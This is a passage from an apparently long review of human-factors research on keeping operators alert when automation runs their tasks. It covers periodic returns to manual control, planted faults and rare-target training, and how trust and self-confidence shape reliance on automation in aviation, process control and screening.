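The ten minutes of manual control may have renewed knowledge of the task that had faded, such as how a pointer moves when an engine malfunctions. Or they may have refreshed people's attention, either by getting them back into the habit of checking the gauges or by breaking up a dull stretch. A third possibility is that people changed their minds about the automation. With it off, they had to handle every malfunction themselves, so they saw how often the engines malfunctioned and may have stopped assuming that a green light meant a healthy engine.

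Renewed knowledge looks like the least likely of these explanations. People caught malfunctions well when they had nothing else to do, and it's hard to believe they forgot how within 40 minutes, remembered, and then forgot again.

A changed view of the automation is a more plausible explanation. In the 1993 experiments, people whose automation kept changing in reliability caught most of its failures, although they never returned to manual control of the gauges between blocks. *Return to Manual Control After Monitoring Automated Systems* (Avril, Navarro and colleagues, 2020) adds evidence on where people looked. In that study, 80 students worked for 90 minutes on a newer version of the simulation, with automation at one of four levels of reliability. Some students had two manual sessions, and others had automation throughout. With or without the manual sessions, students spent more time looking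 at the automated task when the automation was 0% reliable than when it was 100% reliable. So people adjust how much they watch the automation to how well it performs.

The manual sessions also affected looking time, but the abstract does not specify whether it increased or decreased. Even if students looked more, they may not have caught more failures.

Refreshed attention fits the fading best, since attention to a dull task is just the kind of thing that wears off in half an hour. But that is an inference. Three further experiments would test it more directly:

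- Give one group ten minutes of rest, or of some unrelated manual task. If they improve as much as people who took back the gauges, the break did the work.
- Tell another group how many malfunctions the automation has missed so far, and leave it switched on. If they improve as much, then what people needed was a more realistic view of the automation.
- Test people again the next day. Renewed knowledge should survive a night's sleep, and refreshed attention should not.

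Researchers should also count false alarms in each case. The early accounts of the 1996 experiment give only the share of failures caught, so they don't show whether people became better at distinguishing faults from normal readings (a higher d′) or just more willing to press the key.

A coffee break or a memo about the automation's past performance costs much less than switching the automation off for practice.

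### What people notice while flying by hand

A return to manual control is supposed to help because people notice more when they do a task themselves. In the Catholic University experiments, participants noticed more while they monitored the gauges themselves. The evidence from other tasks is mixed.

Kessel and Wickens reported in 1982 that people controlling a simple tracking task were quicker to notice a change in how it responded than people who only watched. *Pilot problem detection during manual and automated flight* (van den Eijkel, Landman and colleagues, 2025) cites that result and others that agree with it. But it also cites simulator studies of large jets in which people watching an autopilot noticed deviations in heading and pitch sooner than people flying by hand. Flying a jet takes more effort than a simple tracking task, which may have left the people flying by hand with less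 attention for anything else.

Van den Eijkel's team at Delft University of Technology tested 20 airline pilots in a moving simulator of a small twin-engined aircraft. Each pilot faced each of two gradual problems twice, once while flying by hand and once on autopilot. In one problem, an engine lost all its power over a minute, and in the other, ice built up and made the aircraft slowly pitch up. The pilots thought the purpose was to judge how realistic the simulator was, and the researchers mixed in other flights to make the problems harder to recognise the second time.

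Pilots took about 20 seconds on average to notice the engine failure, whether they were flying by hand or on autopilot. On autopilot, most spotted it from a falling pressure reading, while most felt the aircraft roll and yaw when flying by hand. They noticed the ice after about 70 seconds by hand and 78 on autopilot, but this difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.058).

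The averages don't show the more worrying cases. Eight of the 20 pilots noticed the ice only when the aircraft began to stall with the autopilot on, and two did so while flying by hand. The two flying by hand seem to have been correcting for the problem without realising it, by pushing the nose down or trimming a little at a time. This is uncomfortable for advocates of manual practice, because a person can compensate for a fault so skilfully that he doesn't notice he is doing it.

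The experiment compared manual flight with automated flight. It did not test whether pilots monitor the autopilot better after flying by hand, but it does help in choosing which tasks to do manually. Hand flying seems most useful when pilots can feel a failure through the controls, and less useful when the failure appears on an instrument that they would have time to read if the autopilot were flying.

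The Delft team also found that pilots who kept their hands on the control column during automated flight noticed the ice 23 seconds earlier, on average, than those who didn't. On this aircraft, the column moves when the autopilot steers. The pilots chose where to put their hands, so the more watchful ones may have been more likely to hold the column. Still, the habit takes little effort and is easier than switching the autopilot off. Pilots in the study commented that their employer recommends keeping hands near the controls below 10,000 feet.

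### When to hand the task back

The manual periods that improved detection at the Catholic University all lasted ten minutes. The researchers did not compare them with shorter or longer periods, so ten minutes may not be the best length, and an organisation could reasonably start with whatever length fits its work.

The simulation is only a rough guide to when operators should return to manual control. Detection of malfunctions had dropped after about 20 minutes of automation, so a return after 40 minutes is rather late. But participants faced sixteen malfunctions every ten minutes, while a control room might see one a month. Attention could decline faster or slower in a control room, and the only way to find out is to test the people who work there.

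An organisation also has to decide whether to hand the task back on a fixed schedule or only to people who are doing badly. In the 1996 experiment, both helped by about the same amount, but the experiment probably did little to test the difference between them. One of the early accounts says that people in the performance-based group got the gauges back if they had caught fewer than 57% of the failures. The average was about 35%, so most of them presumably had the same ten minutes of manual control as everyone in the scheduled group.

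A performance trigger is hard to use outside the laboratory. If the automation fails twice a year, nobody can tell whether an operator is catching 57% of its failures unless someone introduces extra ones.

Another way to look for signs that someone is about to miss an automation failure is to ask them how they feel. Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*. They had 204 students do a simulated air traffic control task for three half-hour sessions. For half the students, the automation resolved conflicts between aircraft by itself. For the rest, it only highlighted pairs of aircraft that might conflict, and the students had to decide what to do. Both versions missed six of the 30 conflicts. Every three minutes, students rated their workload, tiredness, trust in the automation and engagement with the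 task from 1 to 10.

Students whose automation did everything took about 12 seconds longer to resolve the conflicts it missed, though they resolved about as many. Across both versions, the odds of resolving a missed conflict fell by a factor of 1.75 for each point that a student's perceived workload rose above their own average, and by a factor of 1.4 for each such rise in tiredness. The odds improved as trust rose, perhaps because students had learned when they could rely on the automation. Engagement did not predict performance across the two versions, which slightly weakens the idea that manual work helps by keeping people engaged.

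These numbers are not yet reliable enough to base a trigger on. An earlier study of 102 students by the same team found that they reacted more slowly after their trust rose, and that workload made no difference. The new study reproduced neither finding, although one of its conditions used the same automation.

The workload result suggests a danger in handing tasks back to operators who are doing badly. If they are missing failures because they're overloaded, another task will make things worse. Some systems instead automate a task when the operator starts to struggle. A supervisor needs to know why detection has dropped, because ten minutes of manual control may benefit a bored operator, but an overloaded one needs help.

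Some evidence supports letting people choose when to switch between automation and manual control. In one experiment in Morrison's report, people either turned on the automation of the tracking task themselves or had a computer turn it on at the times another participant had chosen. Both arrangements slightly worsened performance, but less so when people chose. In another experiment in the report, however, tired participants who were managing their fuel badly used the optional automation less, when it could have helped them. People may not be good judges of when to switch in either direction.

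### What switching costs

Each return to manual control adds two handovers, one in each direction. A modest number of handovers seems harmless. In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Hilburn and colleagues, 1991), 24 people who weren't pilots alternated between manual and automated control every ten minutes, and they did a task by hand no worse after ten minutes of automation. But in the experiment on who should control the automation, people switched between three and ten times in 20 minutes, and performance was worse when there were more switches. That analysis was preliminary, and people who chose when to switch may have switched more because they were struggling.

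People can also lose track of whether they or the automation are handling a task. Montgomery (2001), in *Effects of Selected Task Performance Criteria at Initiating Adaptive Task Reallocations*, had 17 students control the water levels in imaginary reservoirs while watching gauges that a computer could take over. When the computer did the switching, students more often pressed keys for gauges the automation was already handling. They made this error most when the computer switched in both directions. In a second experiment, the computer signalled when to switch but the students made the switch themselves, and there were fewer such errors. Workplaces could take the same simple precaution by using a schedule or signal to set the time of the return and letting the person make the switch.

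A student who presses the wrong key in a laboratory does no harm. The opposite mistake, believing that the automation is on when it isn't, is roughly what happened with the autothrottle on Asiana 214. *Auditory Cueing Effects on Human Performance with an Adaptive System* (2002), a thesis from North Carolina State University, notes that systems that pass tasks back and forth between people and automation still had trouble keeping people informed of these changes, and that few were used outside the laboratory.

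The main drawback of a ten-minute return to manual control may be the malfunctions people miss during it. Suppose that 16 malfunctions occur every ten minutes, the automation catches 14, and the person catches 35% of the rest. Together they miss about 1.3 every ten minutes. With the automation off, a person who catches 75% misses four. If ten minutes by hand raises the person's detection rate to 62% for the next 40 minutes, when the automation is back on, the two together miss about 0.8 every ten minutes. Over the whole 50 minutes, about 7 malfunctions are missed, compared with 6.5 if the automation had stayed on, so the system is slightly less safe even though the practice makes the person more attentive.

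By the same calculation, if the automation catches only 9 of 16 malfunctions, practice would reduce the number missed from about 23 to about 15. These figures combine results from different experiments, so they only illustrate the trade-off. The trade-off becomes less favourable to practice as automation improves, and most automation in aircraft and power plants is far better than either version in the simulation.

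An organisation can make short returns to manual control less risky by scheduling them in quiet periods, having a colleague watch as well, or leaving the automation running in the background to step in when the person misses something. However, people who know that the automation will catch their mistakes may not try as hard, and would then lose some of the benefit of working manually.

Hancock (2013), in *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance*, regards handovers as the main obstacle to passing whole tasks back and forth over the long term, and proposes splitting a task so that the person always does part of it. He had 12 pilots fly a simulator in which a computer either found, identified and fired at targets by itself or left the firing to them. Pilots who did the firing responded faster to the warning lights and gauges that they also had to watch.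 Splitting a task doesn't work in every case. When Navy researchers split the gauge-watching task between person and computer, people reported a higher workload and were poorly aware of how the automation was performing, probably because they first had to work out whose job it was to handle each malfunction.

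## Practising with automation failures and planted faults

People who do a task by hand know that the automation is off and that nobody else is watching the gauges, so they watch them. When automation fails, they often get no such cue. The alarm stays silent, or the screen shows a believable but wrong diagnosis, and they have to discover the problem with no apparent reason to look for one. Unaided practice can therefore leave someone able to land the aircraft or find the tumour without ever leading them to doubt the automation.

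People can practise spotting automation failures only when the automation is switched on and failing. Real failures are rare, so someone has to stage them in training or plant faults in ordinary work.

### Being warned and being caught out

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, psychologists at the Berlin Institute of Technology, tested the use of failures in training with a simulated spacecraft life-support system. The system normally keeps oxygen, pressure and temperature within limits by itself. When a valve leaks or a sensor breaks, a computer aid raises an alarm, displays a diagnosis and lists the steps for fixing the fault. Operators can check the aid by clicking on tank levels, flow rates and graphs. Each reading disappears after ten seconds, so the clicks are a fair record of how much they check.

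Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) used this kind of simulation with 24 participants to test whether rare failures during training would make people check more. Experiencing failures reduced careless checking but didn't eliminate it. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012), a later paper from the same group, reports that about 21% of these participants followed the aid when it later displayed a wrong diagnosis. That is about five people, too few to show how much the training protected against this error. Those who followed the wrong diagnosis had generally checked less.

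Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained students with missed alarms instead. The students first spent a four-hour session learning to find and fix faults by hand. On another day, they learned to use the aid in three 20-minute units, with ten faults in all. For half the students, the aid missed two of the ten faults, and the experimenter gave feedback after each unit so that nobody could overlook the misses. For the other half, the aid worked perfectly. The experimenters warned both groups that the aid could fail and told them to check it.

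In the test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly and gave no alarm for the tenth. Of the students who had only been warned, 80% missed the tenth fault, compared with 18% of those who had experienced missed alarms in training. These percentages are rough because the groups appear to have been small (8 out of 10 and 2 out of 11 would fit). The second group had already been checking more, making about 19 clicks a minute in quiet periods, compared with 14 in the first group.

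Most people missed a silent failure even after four hours of practice by hand and an explicit warning. Everybody had the manual session, so the experiment can't show whether it helped.

Three faults later, the aid missed another one. This time the groups did about equally well, with 22% of the warned students and 18% of the others missing it. The warned students seem to have learned from one failure during the test what the others had learned in training. The advantage of training may simply be that people first learn this where a missed fault does no damage.

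The students also learned to check only for the kind of failure they had met. For the last fault, the aid displayed a wrong diagnosis, and 74% of the students followed it, in about equal numbers from both groups. Experience with missed alarms had made students check more while the aid was silent, but not when it displayed a diagnosis. Bahner and colleagues describe a 2006 experiment in which students who had met wrong diagnoses checked later diagnoses more carefully, but did not check more while the aid was silent. Responding this narrowly is partly sensible, since an aid can be good at one job and bad at another. But it means that training has to include a failure of each of the automation's functions.

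### How long the effect lasts

Automation usually goes back to working well after a failure, but having seen the failure may still make people less likely to follow a later error. In a study of 88 engineering students by Manzey and colleagues, half received a wrong diagnosis from an automated aid at the start of the session. The aid then gave everyone either five or twenty correct diagnoses, followed by a wrong one. Two of the 44 students who had seen the earlier failure (4.5%) followed the final wrong diagnosis, compared with nine of the 44 who hadn't (20%). These numbers are small enough that a few different decisions would have changed the result. Whether students had seen five or twenty correct diagnoses made no reliable difference.

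Students' trust ratings fell sharply after the early failure and recovered after about twenty correct diagnoses, but the extra checking continued. Over the same two hours, students who had experienced the failure looked at 97% of the readings they needed to verify each diagnosis, compared with 92% for students who hadn't. A manager who measured only trust would have wrongly concluded that the effect had worn off.

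Manzey and colleagues point out that participants had only a couple of hours in the laboratory to develop habits that take months or years to form in real workplaces. The extra checking could fade over weeks. The ratings measured trust in the aid, so they don't show whether experiencing failures changes people's confidence in their own ability.

Checking more readings doesn't help people who have stopped paying attention to them. Of the 11 students who followed the last wrong diagnosis, five had looked at every reading that could have exposed it. When the experimenters stopped the simulation and asked what they had seen, four of the five got it wrong. Three said the nitrogen flow was normal when it was much lower than normal. In another experiment in the paper, students who caught a wrong diagnosis spent longer on each reading when the readings didn't fit, while those who followed it went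 at their usual pace. A planted fault can reveal this inattention even when a log shows that every check was completed.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, seems more pessimistic. It concludes that simple practice cannot overcome complacency, and that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's advice instead of checking the evidence oneself. The experiments fit that conclusion if "prevent" means "eliminate". Students who had experienced failures made fewer mistakes, but some still missed a silent fault or followed bad advice, so an organisation that trains with failures still needs its other safeguards.

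### When there is hardly ever anything to find

In some jobs, people miss things mainly because those things are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) note in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* that only about 0.3% of routine mammograms contain a cancer. In their artificial search task, people missed about 30% of targets when 1% of the images contained one, far more than when half of the images did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect.

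Much of the low-prevalence effect is a change in the response criterion. In the conference poster *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, Patrick Cox (2026) explains that when targets are rare, people usually have fewer false alarms as well as fewer hits, which suggests that they want more evidence before saying yes. They also seem to stop searching sooner when they find nothing in an image.

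Several obvious remedies for missed targets work only partly or not at all. In seven experiments in 2007, Wolfe and other colleagues gave people "speeding tickets" for answering too fast. People slowed down but were no more accurate. Letting people correct their last answer helps when they have pressed the wrong key out of habit, but in harder searches it reduces misses without eliminating them. Telling people when a target is more likely doesn't seem to help. Lau and Huang (2010) told people that one background colour meant a 10% chance of a target and another meant 50%. The colours affected how long people took to decide that nothing was there, but not how many targets they missed. The overall frequency of targets seems to matter more than what people expect of a particular image.

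Only one technique in the 2007 experiments worked. Targets were rare for long stretches, and Wolfe's team interrupted these with short bursts in which targets were common and people learned after each image whether they had been right. People then caught more targets in the long stretches, where they got no feedback. The bursts worked by making people more willing to report a target, so an organisation that copies them should expect more false alarms.

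The lack of feedback between bursts may also matter. When targets are rare, almost all feedback confirms that nothing was there, which may encourage people to keep saying no. But in some experiments without feedback, people counted more doubtful items as targets when targets became rarer.

Airport security uses threat image projection, in which software occasionally adds a fictional gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a real bag and then shows the screener whether she caught it. This gives her some practice with feedback. It also lets her employer calculate a hit rate, which real threats are too rare to provide.

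Occasional fictional threats are unlikely to cure the low-prevalence effect, because they leave targets rare. If a screener sees 1,000 bags and one contains a real threat, ten fictional threats raise the share of bags containing a threat from 0.1% to about 1%, the level at which Wolfe's volunteers missed 30% of targets. To raise the share to half, the software would have to add fictional threats to about 500 of the bags. Occasional fictional threats can reveal that a screener has become too cautious about reporting threats, but a burst of frequent targets is more likely to change her criterion. A screener who catches the fictional threats may still miss real ones that look different.

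### How to plant faults

A workplace can use both short bursts of frequent targets, which the search experiments support, and a few unexpected automation failures, which the Berlin experiments support. The procedure below is based on these results where possible and on judgment elsewhere.

1. List everything the automation does for the operator and how each part could fail. It might miss a fault, display a wrong diagnosis, raise a false alarm or stop working without warning.
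2. Start in a simulator or with recorded cases. Give each person at least one failure of every kind on the list before they rely on the automation in real work.
3. If people search for rare things, add short practice blocks in which about half the cases contain something, and tell people after each case whether they were right. Ten minutes at the start of a shift is a reasonable first guess at the length.
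4. Plant a few faults in ordinary work if this is safe. Tell staff that it happens and why, but not when. Choose the times and types at random, and vary how obvious the faults are.
5. Keep planted failures rare compared with the times staff see the automation work. One for every twenty successes is a cautious start, since that is roughly how many the Berlin students needed to regain their trust. If an alarm goes off correctly only ten times a year, this allows one planted miss every two years, and most of the practice has to happen in a simulator.
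6. Tell people the result soon afterwards, especially if they missed the fault. Otherwise they learn only that the automation was quiet and nothing bad happened. Show them which reading would have exposed the fault.
7. Record false alarms as well as hits, and keep the results for planted and real faults separate.

A planted fault must not affect the process. The organiser can change what one screen displays while automatic protection keeps using the real data. A colleague who knows about the test should watch the real readings, and the software should remove the fault and announce the test before anyone can take a harmful action. If a real problem appears, the test ends immediately. After a fictional threat, the screener has to check the real bag again, because the fictional gun may have distracted her from a real one.

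If nobody can meet these conditions, the fault should be planted in a simulator. For example, a hospital can show doctors recorded colonoscopies that include a growth the AI missed, but it should not hide a growth from a doctor who is examining a patient.

### How planted faults go wrong

Too many planted faults can make people distrust a good system. Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey, in *Operators' Adaption to Unreliability of Alarm Systems* (2012), tested 65 students on the desktop flight simulation that the Catholic University researchers had used. Most had a gauge alarm that missed between one and five of every sixteen malfunctions. Those whose alarm missed five spent as much time looking at the gauges as students with no alarm. By the last ten minutes, they and their alarm together caught about as many malfunctions as the other groups with alarms. But their steering, which had started better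 than everyone else's, got worse while everyone else's improved.

An alarm that misses five in sixteen faults is 69% reliable. Onnasch and colleagues cite a review of 22 studies which found that people can do worse with automation than without it when its reliability is below about 70%. A few planted faults can make a good alarm appear that unreliable. If an alarm catches all ten real faults in a year and the organiser plants five faults that it misses, staff will have seen it catch ten out of fifteen, or 67%.

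The remedy is to tell people which failures were planted and show them the system's real record, including its real failures, so that they don't conclude that it only fails in tests. This matters most for people who think automation either works perfectly or is broken, because they lose more trust after an error, as Merritt and colleagues note. Planted false alarms should be especially rare, because false alarms are a common reason people neglect useful automation, according to Parasuraman and Riley's *Humans and Automation* (1997).

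Staff may also learn to spot the tests. If planted faults always come on Tuesday mornings, or a fictional gun has unnaturally sharp edges, people can score well by recognising the test. The Berlin researchers told all 88 students to expect five half-hour blocks but gave each of them at most four, so that nobody could guess when the final fault was due. Random timing serves the same purpose at work. Organisers can check whether staff recognise the tests by asking them to sort a mixture of old planted and real faults. If staff can tell them apart, the planted faults need redesigning.

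A worse mistake is to assume that a real fault is a test and wait for the organiser to say so. Staff should therefore treat every fault as real until the organiser tells them otherwise.

Finally, people may prepare only for the failures they have rehearsed. The clearest example is the students who had experienced missed alarms and then followed a wrong diagnosis. Similarly, the pilots in Casner's study handled familiar emergencies worse when these came as a surprise. The organiser should keep adding new faults and retire those that everyone now recognises.

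However, no list of planted faults will be complete. Bainbridge argued that operators work out what to do in unusual situations from what they know about how the process behaves. Someone who has controlled the pressure by hand may notice that a reading makes no sense even if no drill has included that fault. This is a good reason to keep some unaided practice alongside the planted faults, although the Berlin experiments can't confirm the benefit because every group received manual training.

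## Matching confidence to ability

People learn from planted faults what the automation can get wrong, but whether they step in also depends on how well they think they can do the task themselves. An operator who has just seen a controller fail may leave it running because she expects to do worse by hand. A colleague who thinks he is better than the controller may switch it off even when it works well.

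Unaided practice could change both of their minds, though not necessarily for the better.

### Trust minus self-confidence

In the early 1990s, John Lee and Neville Moray studied this choice with a simulated pasteurisation plant. The plant had two pumps and a heater, each of which people could control by hand or leave to an automatic controller. In the first experiment, which Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021) describe in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, participants completed 10 training trials and 50 experimental trials over three days and rated their trust on a ten-point scale after each one. On trials 26 and 40, a pump stopped responding accurately. Trust grew slowly while the pump was reliable and fell sharply after each fault.

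*Building the LEM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation* (Raeth and Reising, 1998) adapts the results for fighter cockpits and gives the average fault size as 15% to 35%. With a 20% fault, a pump set to 100 might deliver 80 or 120. The paper also reprints the equation Lee and Moray fitted to the trust ratings. By that equation, a 35% fault lowers a person's trust by about three points in the trial when it happens. If the pump then works properly, trust is only about half a point below its old level one trial later. Any loss of output lowers trust further. According to Lewis, Sycara and Walker in *The Role of Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, when a fault continued, trust took six trials to reach its lowest point and then gradually recovered even though the plant was still faulty.

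Trust alone didn't explain what people did, so Lee and Moray also had them rate their confidence in controlling the plant by hand. People tended to use the automation when they trusted it more than they trusted themselves, and to work by hand when the reverse was true. In *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, Lee (1992) reports that a statistical model based on trust, self-confidence and individual biases accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variation in how much people used the three controllers. Another experiment with different faults gave similar results.

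Those percentages are high, but trust and self-confidence account for only part of them. In the version of the model that Raeth and Reising restate, a person's use of automation depends on four things: how much they used it last time, their trust minus their self-confidence, their general liking for automation, and chance. Habits and general liking alone could probably predict a person's behaviour fairly well.

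A simplified version with invented weights shows how the difference works:

use now = 0.5 × use last time + 5 × (trust − self-confidence) + personal bias

Here "use" is the percentage of the time someone leaves the controller on. Suppose an operator rates her trust at 8 and her self-confidence at 6, and her personal bias is 30. The difference is +2, and she uses the controller 80% of the time, because 0.5 × 80 + 5 × 2 + 30 = 80. She then practises by hand, and her self-confidence rises to 9. The difference is now −1. She uses the controller 65% of the time in the next session and 57.5% in the one after, and eventually settles at 50%. An organiser who looked only at the first session after the practice would see half of the change.

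A colleague might give the same ratings but have a personal bias of 35. He would use the controller 90% of the time before practice and 60% afterwards. Lee found that such biases matched people's general attitudes towards automation, so it is reasonable to expect two people with the same trust and self-confidence to behave differently.

A planted fault could have had the same effect on the first operator. If it had cut her trust from 8 to 5 and left her self-confidence at 6, the difference would also have been −1. She would have worked by hand just as often, but because she trusted the controller less, not because she had become more confident in herself. People who run practice programmes should ask about both trust and self-confidence, since a change in behaviour doesn't show which has changed.

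### Exceptions to the rule

People don't always give up manual control when it stops working. Lee and Moray (1992) report in *Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process* that when disturbances made the plant hard to control by hand, very few people switched to automatic control, and some continued by hand until the plant failed catastrophically. When faults disabled the automatic control instead, people did switch to manual. Those who stayed with manual control may have been slow to admit that they could no longer control the plant, or too busy trying to control it to consider switching. In either case, high self-confidence would not have helped them.

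Later experiments have produced mixed evidence on how widely the rule applies. Lewis and colleagues cite one in which only trust minus self-confidence predicted reliance on automation. They cite another, with a higher level of automation, in which the rule failed. In that experiment, trust depended on how the system behaved, while self-confidence depended on people's own traits and experiences, such as whether they had been responsible for an accident. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, notes that only a small body of research supports the rule for automation that people can turn on and off.

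Lee, Yamani and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting human-machine trust*, repeated a related 1996 experiment by Muir and Moray, also with a simulated pasteuriser, and got different results about how trust develops. Their result is a good reason to repeat the experiments that tested trust minus self-confidence, although they didn't test that measure themselves.

In both of the later experiments in Lewis and colleagues' review, changes in the automation's reliability did not change people's self-confidence. If that is generally true, showing people that a machine can fail does not teach them how well they would do without it, so they have to try the task themselves.

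Trying the task can also affect trust in the machine. Yang and colleagues showed 75 people 150 pictures, then asked them 40 times which of two pictures they had seen before. Each time, people chose alone, rated their confidence, saw a recommendation from an automated aid and chose again. They then learned whether their final answer was right and rated their trust in the aid. Good advice increased trust more when people's first choice had been wrong, and bad advice reduced it more when their first choice had been right, although the second difference was only marginal.

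Unaided practice won't always make people use automation less. Someone who discovers that the machine does the task better than she does may lose some self-confidence and gain some trust in the machine, and then leave it on more often. If she was overconfident before, this is a good result, because her confidence is now closer to her ability.

### Do confident people catch more failures?

Lee and Moray mainly studied whether people used the automation. In *The Relationship of Self-Efficacy and Complacency in Pilot-Automation Interaction*, Prinzel (2002) examined whether confident people are also better at catching the automation's failures while it is running. This NASA study is the most direct evidence that self-confidence and automation complacency are connected, but it should be interpreted cautiously.

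Thirty people aged 18 to 39 took part. Twenty were learning to fly, six were licensed to fly in good visibility, and four had spent a lot of time on Microsoft Flight Simulator. None had flown more than 110 hours. They first spent half an hour on a dull vigilance task, in which a pair of lines appeared on a screen 30 times a minute. Once a minute, the lines were two millimetres taller than usual, and people had to press the space bar. They also filled in a questionnaire about how confident they were that they could do it.

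Prinzel divided the participants at the median into high-confidence and low-confidence halves. The two halves were about equally good at spotting the taller lines. Prinzel had chosen participants who were similarly good at this, so that any later difference would be hard to attribute to ability.

A week later, everyone returned for four half-hour sessions on the flight simulation that the Catholic University researchers had used. They again had to catch the gauge malfunctions that the automation missed, and the automation's reliability was either constant or alternating. The tasks also varied in difficulty, and people could hand the tracking task to the automation.

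The high-confidence group had a mean detection score of 0.89 and the low-confidence group 0.74, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Prinzel's formula averages the hit rate and the share of normal events that people correctly leave alone, so if nobody had raised a false alarm, the groups would have caught about 78% and 48% of the malfunctions the automation missed. The low-confidence group did especially badly when the automation's reliability was constant. Prinzel concluded that only people with low confidence became complacent, and only in that condition. The groups managed their fuel equally well.

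Under heavy workload, however, nobody in the high-confidence group handed the tracking to the automation, while 87% of the low-confidence group did. According to Prinzel, the low-confidence group did significantly better, probably because they had more attention to spare for the gauges. The high-confidence group also found the workload more demanding. Prinzel calls self-efficacy a "double-edged sword" because it seemed to protect people from complacency but also stopped them from accepting help.

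Prinzel compared people who already differed in confidence and did not try to change it, so the study doesn't establish that practice would improve monitoring by making people more confident. The groups may have differed in other ways too. A conscientious person, for example, might both rate herself highly and watch the gauges more carefully. Splitting people at the median also puts two people with almost the same score into opposite groups. The questionnaire measured confidence in spotting slightly taller lines, not in flying an aircraft without the autopilot. Most participants were student pilots, who may respond to automation differently from people who have used it for years.

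The statistics are also odd. The F value, which compares the difference between groups with the variation within them, is 247.82 for the difference in detection between the two groups. With 15 people in each group, this means their averages were almost six standard deviations apart. The average heights of men and women are only about two standard deviations apart. If the figure is right, practically everyone in the confident group outscored practically everyone in the other, even though only a questionnaire was used to divide them. One of the F values for workload is 1,120.90. Values this large are very rare in psychology, and there may be a mistake in the analysis or the report.

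Prinzel claims that the low-confidence group did better under heavy workload, but only in the discussion and without giving any scores. Prinzel also describes constant and alternating reliability inconsistently, first as conditions for different people and then as sessions that everybody did. These problems don't prove that the findings are wrong, but they make the gap between 0.89 and 0.74 too weak a basis for designing a training programme.

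The finding about handing over the tracking is simpler and easier to believe. It corresponds to about 13 of 15 people in one group and none in the other, and it resembles what Lee and Moray saw when people kept control of a failing plant. It suggests that confident people need to practice giving a task to the automation when they are overloaded, as well as taking it back.

### Does confidence fall without practice?

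People who favour regular unaided practice sometimes describe a loop in which someone who rarely works by hand loses confidence, leaves more of the work to the automation and so gets even less practice. Pilots who are reluctant to fly manually and office workers who doubt themselves without AI both seem to fit this description.

The best-supported claim is that people with less self-confidence use automation more. Lee and Moray's experiments support this, as does the behaviour of the low-confidence group in Prinzel's study. But in these studies, people either arrived with their level of confidence or it changed with events in the plant. An experiment that raised the confidence of a randomly chosen group and left everyone else's alone would be more convincing.

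People who use automation more almost by definition get less practice at the automated task, unless their employer schedules some. It is less certain that people who stop practising lose confidence. The Asiana trainees doubted their visual approaches, but they may never have felt confident about them. None of the experiments above followed people through months without practice to see whether their confidence fell.

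There is another possibility, which is that unused confidence stays where it was. Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators’ Reliance on Automation*, built a mathematical model of how people choose between automatic and manual control. Self-confidence in the model gradually follows what people believe about their own ability. In one version, people learn about that ability only while they are working by hand:

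While working by hand: new belief = old belief + b₁ × (true ability − old belief)

While the automation works: new belief = old belief + b₀ × (initial belief − old belief)

The numbers b₁ and b₀ set how quickly the belief changes. It moves towards the truth when the person works by hand, and back towards their initial belief when they leave the automation on.

For example, an operator might once have correctly rated his ability at 80 out of 100. After years of automation, his real ability has slipped to 60, but under these rules he still believes it is 80. If he starts practising and b₁ is 0.3, his belief falls to 74 after one session, about 70 after two and about 67 after three. If he stops, it drifts back up towards 80. A colleague whose real ability is 70 but who has always rated it at 40 leaves the automation on because she thinks she is bad at the task. She therefore never finds out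 that she is better than she thinks, and her confidence stays low but does not keep falling.

These rules are assumptions and do not show what happens to real people over months. Under them, a lack of practice can leave some people overconfident and others underconfident, while the loop predicts only underconfidence. An organisation that asked its staff only whether they had lost confidence would miss the overconfident ones, who would report no problem.

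### Pilots who overrated their skills

*Diminishing Skills?* (Gillen, 2010) describes what looks like this overconfidence in airline pilots. Gillen, an airline captain, used data from the regular simulator training of 30 pilots at US airlines. The pilots flew a take-off, an instrument approach, a holding pattern, a missed approach (breaking off a landing and climbing away) and a take-off in which an engine failed at the last moment when they could still have stopped. They had to fly without the autothrottle, the computer-drawn map or the flight director, which shows a pilot where to steer, and nobody had briefed them on the manoeuvres.

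A check pilot graded each manoeuvre from 1 to 5, where 4 meant the pilot had met the standard for an airline transport pilot certificate, the licence airline captains hold. The average grade was below 4 on every manoeuvre, from a high of 3.2 for the take-off to a low of under 2.4 for the holding pattern, which pilots hardly ever fly this way.

All the pilots agreed that they could fly a take-off with an engine failure, an instrument approach and a missed approach on basic instruments alone, 53% of them strongly and 47% somewhat. Yet 79% also agreed, strongly or somewhat, that their basic instrument skills had declined, though they apparently didn't know by how much. The pilots' answers did not correlate with their grades, and Gillen concluded that they had a "false sense of confidence".

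That conclusion is plausible, but the survey doesn't quite prove it. Pilots reported whether they could fly the manoeuvres, while the check pilot judged whether they met a standard. A grade of 3 meant small deviations that the pilot promptly corrected, so someone who said she could fly an instrument approach and got a 3 was arguably right. The lack of correlation isn't very surprising, because nearly everyone gave one of two favourable answers, which left little variation to compare with the grades of 30 people. Asking each pilot to predict their grade would have been a much better test.

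About 79% of the pilots surveyed agreed that they practised their basic instrument skills often, and 80% strongly agreed that they usually flew by hand below 10,000 feet. But Gillen points out that the survey had no question about whether they had the flight director and other aids on while they did so. A pilot who steers by hand while a display shows him where to steer is practising a different task from the one on which these pilots scored badly.

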